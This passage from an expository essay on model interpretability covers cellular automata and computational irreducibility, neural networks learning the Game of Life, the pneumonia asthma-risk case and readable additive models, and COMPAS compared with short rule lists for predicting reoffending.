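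The first obstacle is that most mathematical models do not show the interactions between a system's parts, whereas an automaton shows every one. The second is the vagueness of ordinary words. The proposed solution is to replace them with terms defined in an axiomatic theory of the domain, and to derive the automaton's rules from the same theory. The third is that symbolic AI lacks a scheme of concepts that applies to every domain, and the proposed solution is a general theory of living systems. The last is combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer to search them all. An automaton does not search, because its rule gives the next state directly, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system and the length of the rules.

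If all this worked, the transparent partner could use rules that anyone can read to check automatically whether a neural network's decisions were reliable, safe and ethical, both during and after training. Developers now rely partly on human feedback for this, which is slow and expensive.

The reply to combinatorial explosion is the easiest part to test, because the paper classes chess as a kind of cellular automaton. The rules of chess are all public, but they only determine which moves are legal. To choose a good move, a player has to compare possible futures, and the number of futures explodes. The grass model avoids this problem because it has no choices to make and follows a single future from a single starting pattern.

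A greater difficulty is that the approach requires a theory of each domain. Kalmykov and Kalmykov could write down everything that mattered about a plant in their ecological models because they had defined the plant themselves. Nobody has comparable axioms for what a sentence means or what makes a photograph a photograph of a cat, and they offer no example in language or vision. They also say that their programme still has to find a universal scheme of concepts and an ethical goal shared by people and machines. They nevertheless write that their analysis "fully confirmed" the hypothesis, although their evidence consists of ecological models.

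The proposal to check neural networks depends on the same missing theory. If a network reads X-rays, for example, an automaton could apply medical rules to a statement such as "there is a shadow on the left lung", but something must first turn millions of pixels into that statement. Neural networks currently do this best, so the check would itself rely on a neural network. It would be much more useful where the inputs are already symbols and the rules are complete, as with legal moves in chess or steps in arithmetic, but ordinary programs already perform such checks without cellular automata.

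*ConwayNet* (2026) is a less ambitious combination. It keeps the neural network and adds to each layer a fixed rule, modelled on the Game of Life, that regulates the layer's activity. According to the paper, people can build memory, signals and logic gates by hand in the Game of Life, but neural networks offer nothing comparable. The added rule is easy to read, but the network still learns its weights from data.

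### Rule 110

Even where the rules are complete and correct, they may not tell anyone what will happen. The best-studied examples are simpler than the Game of Life. Elementary cellular automata consist of a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule must assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight answers as a binary number:

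| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 01101110, is the number 110 written in binary. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. A single 1 in a row of zeros grows to the left, giving 11, 111, 1101 and 11111 in the first four steps. Over longer runs, several kinds of small pattern travel across a regular background and change when they collide.

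Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that these collisions could carry out any computation that a computer can, a property called universality. Matthew Cook, then Wolfram's assistant, proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, using ideas and tools that Wolfram says took several years to develop. The proof arranges the travelling patterns so that they imitate a simple kind of computer that mathematicians already knew to be universal. The Esolang wiki page *Rule 110* notes that the construction needs an infinite row with endlessly repeating patterns on both sides. Nobody has shown that Rule 110 is universal from a finite starting pattern.

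The Game of Life is universal too, which limits what anyone can predict about it. A player can build a starting pattern that imitates a computer program and settles down only if the program stops. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. So no method can determine for every pattern whether it will settle down, even though the rule for a single step can be stated in three sentences.

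### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (2002) argued more generally, in *A New Kind of Science*, that predicting many systems takes almost as many steps of computation as the systems themselves go through. This applies even to predictions for a fixed number of steps. He called it computational irreducibility. An idealised planet is different, because an astronomer can find where it will be in a thousand years by putting the date into a formula, without following every orbit. Wolfram concluded that nearly everything people find complex will lack a simple theory, even when the underlying rules are extremely simple.

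The evidence for this is less firm than the proof about Rule 110. Wolfram inferred from computer experiments that most complex-looking automata are irreducible, but proving that no shortcut exists is very hard. Rule 30, for example, is simple to state. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's current state, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that state. When the automaton starts from a single 1, the column below that cell looks random. Wolfram has offered prizes for determining whether the column ever begins to repeat, whether 0 and 1 appear equally often in the long run, and how much work it takes to compute a given entry.

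Two papers from September 2026 narrow the possibilities but don't answer these questions. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* rules out the simplest kind of repetition, in which the column stays at one value, but longer repeating cycles remain possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* considers one kind of shortcut, a machine that reads the step number in binary, starting from the last digit, and outputs the colour of the centre cell at that step. For step one million, it would read only 20 digits. Using the first 131,072 entries of the column, the paper proves that any such machine would need at least 8,191 internal states. This makes a simple shortcut of that kind less likely, but a large machine or a different method could still exist.

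### Describing automata more coarsely

However, people rarely need to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether an automaton that is unpredictable in detail might be predictable in outline.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a fixed table to replace each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a second automaton that runs on the coarse cells and matches the original exactly. For every starting pattern, running the original for N steps and then coarsening the result must give the same row as coarsening first and running the second automaton for one step.

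Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Its cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with each block treated as one coarse cell that is 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. The coarse cells obey Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This is easy to predict, because every run of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. If ten neighbouring blocks are all 1s and the blocks on either side are not, that coarse run disappears after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of Rule 146. The method gives this answer without running Rule 146, but it does not predict patterns too small to fill a block.

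Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the variants of these made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), also covers Rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a car moves right if the space ahead is empty. With cells grouped in blocks of two, the coarse description distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and tracks how each develops, which might be enough for someone planning a journey.

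The figure of 240 overstates the result because it includes coarse descriptions that give almost no information. Rule 110 is the important case, as it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. It can never produce the sequence 01010, which therefore appears only if somebody puts it in the starting row. If a coarse cell is 1 for that sequence and 0 for everything else, every coarse cell is 0 from the first step on. This prediction is always correct but useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. When they tried to keep more of the behaviour, they could hardly compress Rule 110. They could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, and could do without 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of twelve. Rule 146 does have an informative coarse description, but nobody had proved that the rule was irreducible.

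Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven. The original method had to try every possible table, and there are so many that blocks of seven would have taken it about 10²⁷ years. Their program abandons a table as soon as one entry leads to a contradiction, and it finished the search on a laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six. Many of them lead to the same kind of empty description as Rule 110's. The other 16 rules remained unsolved, and there was still no method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any size. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that a coarse description exists for almost every automaton at a large enough scale.

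*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws the bolder conclusion from this kind of work that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example, like Lillicrap and Kording's, is a gas. The counts for cellular automata do not support such a general claim. Whether a coarse description helps depends on what someone wants to know. The coarse description of Rule 184 can show where a jam will be but not which car will be at its front. No known description of Rule 110 makes the outcome of its computations easy to predict.

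*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) relates the same problem to the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited power needs only the one-step rule, because it can apply the rule as often as necessary, but one with less power must learn something else, such as which patterns tend to form and how they move. The paper demonstrates this with a transformer trained to predict many steps of Rule 54 at once. For a limited observer, the shortest account of the mechanism may therefore not be the most useful account of the behaviour.

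### Teaching a network the Game of Life

A neural network could also learn the short rule itself. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, tested whether this happens. They first designed the smallest network of a standard type that can compute one step of the game, and set its 25 weights and biases by hand. Two neurons look at each cell and its surroundings. If n is the number of live neighbours and c is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the neurons compute

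A = n + 0.1c − 3

B = n + c − 2

and turn any negative result into 0. A third neuron computes B − 10A, again replacing negative results with 0, and a final step pushes the answer close to 0 or 1. The cases that matter are these:

| Live neighbours | Cell now | A | B | B − 10A | Cell next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| 2 | Alive | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| 3 | Dead | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
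| 3 | Alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Alive |
| 4 | Dead | 1 | 2 | −8 | Dead |
| 4 | Alive | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | Dead |

B detects whether there are enough live cells, and A cancels the result when there are too many. A person can read this entire neural network, so neurons and weights do not in themselves make a network unreadable.

Springer and Kenyon then gave networks of the same design random starting weights and trained them on a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. They trained 64 networks of each size and counted a run as a success only if the network ended up making no mistakes. Three of the 64 smallest networks succeeded (4.7%). More than half succeeded once the networks were three times as wide as necessary. Networks predicting two steps at once had to be four times as wide as necessary for more than half to succeed, and those predicting three or more steps succeeded less than half the time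 even at 24 times the necessary width.

The small networks that did succeed had lucky starting weights. When the researchers took one successful set and reversed the sign of a single weight, training failed about 20% of the time, and with four to six reversals it failed more than half the time. The training boards also mattered. When 35% of the cells were alive at the start, the smallest network succeeded 14% of the time, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. Springer and Kenyon suggest that boards near this density contain the most examples of cells that will be alive at the next step, the cases the network has to get right.

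They explain the results by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network learns because some small part of it happened to start with suitable weights. A wider network has more small parts, so it is more likely that one of them starts this way. If this is right, a network may need many more parameters to learn a rule than to express it, so developers who want a compact mechanism cannot rely on getting one by training a compact network.

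Later work shows that the difficulty depends partly on the design. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) keeps the smallest layout but changes the rule each neuron applies to its total. The usual rule replaces negative totals with 0, so the output never falls as the total rises. The Game of Life needs a response that rises and then falls, since a cell can die from having too few live neighbours or too many. With the usual rule, training has to produce that shape by combining two neurons whose outputs offset each other, as A and B do above, whereas a single neuron that applies a quadratic curve can produce it.

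None of Ahmed and Davis's 16 training runs succeeded with the usual activation function. All 128 runs with an adjustable quadratic curve succeeded, and every run still succeeded when the researchers fixed some of the weights and left only 29 adjustable numbers. Ahmed and Davis conclude that a design suited to the problem can replace size. They knew the automaton's rule before they chose the curve, an advantage that researchers who train networks on language or images lack. But a smooth general-purpose function called SiLU succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so knowing the rule was not essential.

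Their networks predicted only one step ahead. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also used minimal networks, but failed to train one to predict three or more steps ahead. It suggests that the game's own unpredictability is the likely cause.

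## A pneumonia risk model and the case for trust

Anyone who trains a network on the Game of Life can check it against the correct rule. Medicine rarely has such a rule, and a model trained on hospital records may learn a pattern that holds in the records but would be dangerous to follow when treating patients. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project based at the University of Pittsburgh that tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home.

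### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. Their data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and signs on the chest X-ray. The researchers trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each finding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

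A typical rule predicted a high risk of death for anyone whose systolic blood pressure was below 60. Another rule, which made no medical sense, predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described this rule two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

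Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care. Hospital records would show only the 5%, well below the 11% for all patients. The records would be accurate, and the rule that asthmatic patients are at lower risk would help a hospital forecast its deaths. But a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

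The project's researchers already knew about the general problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned that relying on a model trained only on hospital patients means assuming that people with a low death rate in hospital would be just as safe at home. They could say this without reading any rules because they knew where the data came from, but reading the rules showed which patients were in danger.

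The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a different measure and found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

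The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more intensively, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

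### Scoring a patient

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. Logistic regression gives each finding a fixed weight, so it normally treats every extra year of age as having the same effect. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a curve, which can stay flat up to the age of 50 and then climb. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for pairs of findings:

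ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability that the patient will die, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The baseline β₀ is the score of an average patient. Each fⱼ is a graph that turns one finding, xⱼ, into a risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for two findings together. The training procedure fits the single graphs first and then adds pairs that explain some of the remaining error. It added ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms.

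This example uses an invented patient, aged 86, with asthma and a temperature of 41.6 °C. The baseline, age and fever scores below are close to the model's own. The asthma score is made up, and the other 53 terms are assumed to sum to zero.

| Term | Patient | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.30 |
| Total | | −1.15 |

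The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.15), or about 24%. If doctors decide that the asthma score only reflects past treatment, they can set it to zero, which raises the total to −0.85 and the probability to 30%. They can also use their own knowledge to redraw the graph. For example, a score of +0.30 for asthma would give this patient a 37% risk. Neither change affects any other graph.

This flexibility also made the model more accurate. On the test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, the additive model without pairs 0.854, and the full model 0.858. Two less readable methods, random forests and LogitBoost, scored 0.846 and 0.849. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) notes that readable models can often match opaque ones on tabular data, though less easily on images or text.

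The new model learned the asthma pattern again, and its graphs showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because patients with these conditions also got earlier or more intensive care. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the hospitals' database had stored every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, the same value it used for a missing measurement.

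The pneumonia model comes close to meeting all four requirements for an explanatory mechanism. Its graphs can be inspected, and they reproduce each of its predictions exactly. They are few enough to study one by one, and anyone who has them can score a new patient with a calculator. But they explain why the model gives a patient a certain risk, not why patients die. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model is based on correlations, and that the shape of a graph may change if someone adds another finding to the model or removes one.

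### From reading to trust

In a talk about machine learning in healthcare, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features and an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said it would not be safe to use on real patients until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia project shows why someone might hold this view. Researchers who could read the rules found a fault before it harmed anyone, and those who could edit a model removed the fault without starting again.

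A readable model also lets people challenge a single decision. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning. The four terms that raised the score most counted the patient's hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 of them in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Together these terms added 1.11 points, which triples the odds. If the hospital had mixed up two people's records, the patient could point to the wrong number and anyone could recalculate the risk. The patient could do this even though the model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study carefully.

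Finding a fault takes medical knowledge as well as a readable model. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous, but other patterns are harder to judge. For example, the pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity levels or health insurance, but they could not rule out an accident of the data. An expert could miss a harmful pattern because it looks plausible, or delete a true one because it looks strange.

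Trust in a readable model also depends on whether its users notice when it doesn't suit a case. Michael Fine, a physician who took part in the Pittsburgh studies, expected doctors to notice such cases when using another pneumonia prediction model. "We don't view this as a cookbook," he said in *When should you admit*, explaining that doctors also consider factors the model leaves out.

### Clear and opaque models of apartment prices

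In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it well. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of an apartment or eight. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

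In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so this clear, compact version did best on the fourth requirement. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even though they had the most information.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who used the eight-feature model as a black box, although the researchers had expected people who understood the model to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, every group with a model did better than a group without one, but each would have done better still by copying the model's answers.

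To see whether people noticed the model's mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model values it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. People who could see the weight on bathrooms, which might have alerted them to the problem, gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

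Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the formula paid less attention to the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as participants who didn't see it. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they had no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

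The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars at most, and all four experiments used simple models of apartment prices. A doctor knows far more about asthma than most people know about property in Manhattan, and has much stronger reasons to be careful. Still, the experiments show that a person can predict a model's output well without being any better at noticing when it is wrong.

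The researchers had read the model's formula, seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and chosen the apartment for that reason. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula that distracted the participants was therefore useful to people looking for faults. Researchers in Pittsburgh also found the asthma rule while examining readable models before use. The case for readable models is stronger for this kind of inspection than for everyday decisions.

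People may also change how they use a model as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for this situation. It cites a 2026 randomised study of people and machines jointly interpreting recordings of babies' heart rates during labour. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI can show whether the AI helps, but to test whether readability helps, researchers also have to give two groups the same advice and show only one of them how the model produced it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

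### Is testing enough?

Some researchers think that trust should depend on how a model behaves, whether or not anyone can read it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Heart patients learn to trust their pacemakers, and doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. For Shen, trusting an AI system means expecting it to fulfil a contract that sets out the tasks, the kinds of cases and what counts as success. People can judge whether it will do so from evidence about its behaviour, provided they can run the model whenever they like. Rule 30 supports the claim that interpretability is not sufficient, because it is easy to read but hard to predict.

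The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use these drugs because the drugs worked. Plausible explanations have also sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London concludes that preferring a less accurate model just because it is simpler puts patients at risk, and that regulators should instead restrict each model to tasks on which it has proved reliable.

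London also disputes the usual lesson of the asthma case. Asthmatic patients who receive the usual care do have a lower risk of dying, so the model was right about what its data could show. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needs care. Someone who understood the limits of the data could have avoided this mistake without reading the model, as Ambrosino and colleagues' warning shows.

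However, tests can miss conditions that nobody thought to test. The asthma pattern would have passed the usual test on new patients, because those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. Correcting the model's low risk rating for asthmatic patients would probably have lowered its measured accuracy.

Even when a model is tested on the right patients, overall accuracy can be the wrong measure. Ambrosino and colleagues' most accurate set of rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly by labelling almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. One set of rules that achieved this labelled 1,521 patients (35%) low-risk, of whom 15 died. Its overall accuracy was only 45%, because it labelled most of the survivors high-risk.

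Drug trials avoid much of this difficulty because researchers give patients the drug and observe the results. The equivalent for a pneumonia model is a trial in which doctors act on its advice, and Cooper and colleagues said that researchers should preferably validate such predictions in randomised trials. But if nobody had noticed the asthma pattern beforehand, the trial might have revealed it only after asthmatic patients had gone home and died. The Pittsburgh team rejected the neural network because they were planning a clinical trial and did not want to expose patients to faults they could not see. London's comparison with aspirin therefore supports testing models thoroughly, but it does not show that inspecting them first is unnecessary.

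A tester could also look for faults without involving patients, by entering the same imaginary person twice, once with asthma and once without. In an additive model, this comparison gives the effect of asthma for everyone, apart from any pair terms that include asthma. In a neural network, the effect may depend on all the other findings at once. Asthma might raise the predicted risk for most people but lower it for those who also have a fever and low blood pressure. Even if each of the 46 findings were a yes or no, there would be 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, possible patients. Nobody can test them all, so the tester has to guess which combinations matter.

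Shen accepts that interpretability can help when people have not fully specified what they want from a model. This is common in medicine, where a requirement such as "safe for every kind of patient" leaves open which kinds to test. There is little reason to give up the chance to inspect a pneumonia model that has 56 readable terms and is as accurate as an opaque one. The choice is harder when the opaque model is clearly more accurate, because its unknown faults might harm some patients while its better predictions save others.

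Much also depends on whether anyone reviews the model's advice. A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that giving a black box even approximate explanations afterwards can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. A doctor who checks each recommendation may catch a fault that nobody predicted. To make this more likely, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement of a case before they see the model's prediction.

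## Reoffending scores: what a readable model costs in accuracy

The readable pneumonia model was as accurate as the opaque ones. Whether a readable model is less accurate is also a question in American criminal courts. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper on regulation, reports that over the past decade judges and parole boards have increasingly relied on scores that predict whether a person will reoffend. One of the most prominent is COMPAS, whose formula is secret. Researchers have compared it with models only a few lines long.

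### A score that outsiders cannot check

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it dates from the 1990s and now belongs to a company called Equivant. It takes in the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It produces a risk score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 counts as low, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high.

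In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
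| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The company, then called Northpointe, rejected this, relying on a different definition of fairness. By the measure in the last row, a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When rates differ like this, an imperfect score generally cannot make all three measures equal across the two groups.

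Publishing the formula would show what produces the difference, though it would not settle which definition is right. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe disclosed the basics of its formula but not the calculations, so ProPublica had to analyse the scores instead. Using a regression, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later behaviour.

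Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, disputed this after trying to reconstruct part of the formula. The company's documentation describes a weighted sum of several subscales, the defendant's current age and the age at first arrest. At any given age, the lowest score should go to someone with no record who has just been arrested for the first time. If the documentation is right, these lowest scores should fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead they fell along a curve, by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 a year from then until 50, and 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve, the researchers found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

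Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica went wrong by assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands. This could cause a similar error. The regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, so if black defendants in that band are younger on average, it may attribute an effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers behind two of the COMPAS subscales, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

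Secrecy seems to be the only obstacle to understanding COMPAS. If the documentation is broadly right, anyone with the formula could follow it, so COMPAS would become a white-box model once its owner published the formula.

### Three rules from the same county

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the Broward County records to test whether a readable model could predict as well. Their program, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. This is one of the lists it found:

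1. If the defendant is a man aged 18–20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Two invented defendants show how the list works. Daniel is 19 and has no prior offences. He matches the first rule, so the list predicts a new arrest. Maria is 40 and has three prior offences. She is too old for the first two rules and has one offence too few for the third, so the list predicts no new arrest. One more prior offence would reverse her prediction. Daniel's lawyer could object that his prediction is based only on his age and sex, and the judge would know exactly what the objection was about.

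The rule list meets all four requirements for an explanatory mechanism if the behaviour being explained is the prediction. It does not explain why people commit crimes. Angelino and colleagues warn against using it to make policy because it is not a causal model.

"Certifiably optimal" has a precise meaning. CORELS gives each list a penalty, and a lower penalty is better:

penalty = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

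For the list above, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least 0.5% of the people in the training data, or about 31 of 6,217. The program chose from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18–20". These can form about 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five, so checking every list soon becomes impractical.

CORELS avoids most of this work by proving that whole families of lists cannot contain the best one. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, which gives a penalty of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. The first two rules of another list misclassify 34%. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules did not match, so they cannot correct those mistakes. All lists that begin with those two rules will therefore have a penalty of at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, and the program can discard them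 all at once. When it has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that none is better than the best one it found.

The proof applies only to lists built from the supplied conditions, with the chosen λ, on the training data, so Angelino and colleagues also tested whether other kinds of model would predict better. They divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Eight other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, did about as well, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54% of the time.

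The comparison slightly favours the rule lists because CORELS learned from people in the same county. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important mistake in the two-year datasets that ProPublica compiled. Still, other researchers have reached similar results with different models of the same people. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a simple linear formula using only age and number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the formula's accuracy as 67%.

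Further information can still be useful. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, confirmed the Broward result, with 65% accuracy for COMPAS and 68% for a simple regression. They then studied offenders in two other places, where the records included employment, education and drug use. There, ten extra facts about each person made a regression better at ranking people by risk. In one dataset, the half it ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison. The percentage of correct yes-or-no predictions hardly improved, because so few people had a risk above 50% that the best guess was nearly always "no". Accuracy figures like those from Broward can therefore hide a real difference between models. But the model that made good use of the extra facts was still a regression, which is a readable model.

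A short model also gives fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about three-quarters of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Mistakes still happen on short forms. Angelino and colleagues report that officials in serious criminal cases miscalculated a published score with only nine factors, which led to a lawsuit.

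The readable rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new arrests much more often for black defendants than for white ones. The reason is easier to find with the rule lists, though. Their rules treat youth and past crimes as signs of higher risk, and black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, against 2.6 for white defendants. Someone who thinks that these records partly reflect how police treat black people can object to a specific rule.

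### Explaining a black box afterwards

Some developers keep the black box and explain it with a second, simpler model fitted to its predictions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on CORELS, argues against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), writing that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the original model computed would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it disagrees with the model in 10% of cases, a defendant cannot know whether theirs is one of them.

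Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. The rule "this person will be arrested because they are black" might predict its outputs quite well, although the model does not use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, and suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions".

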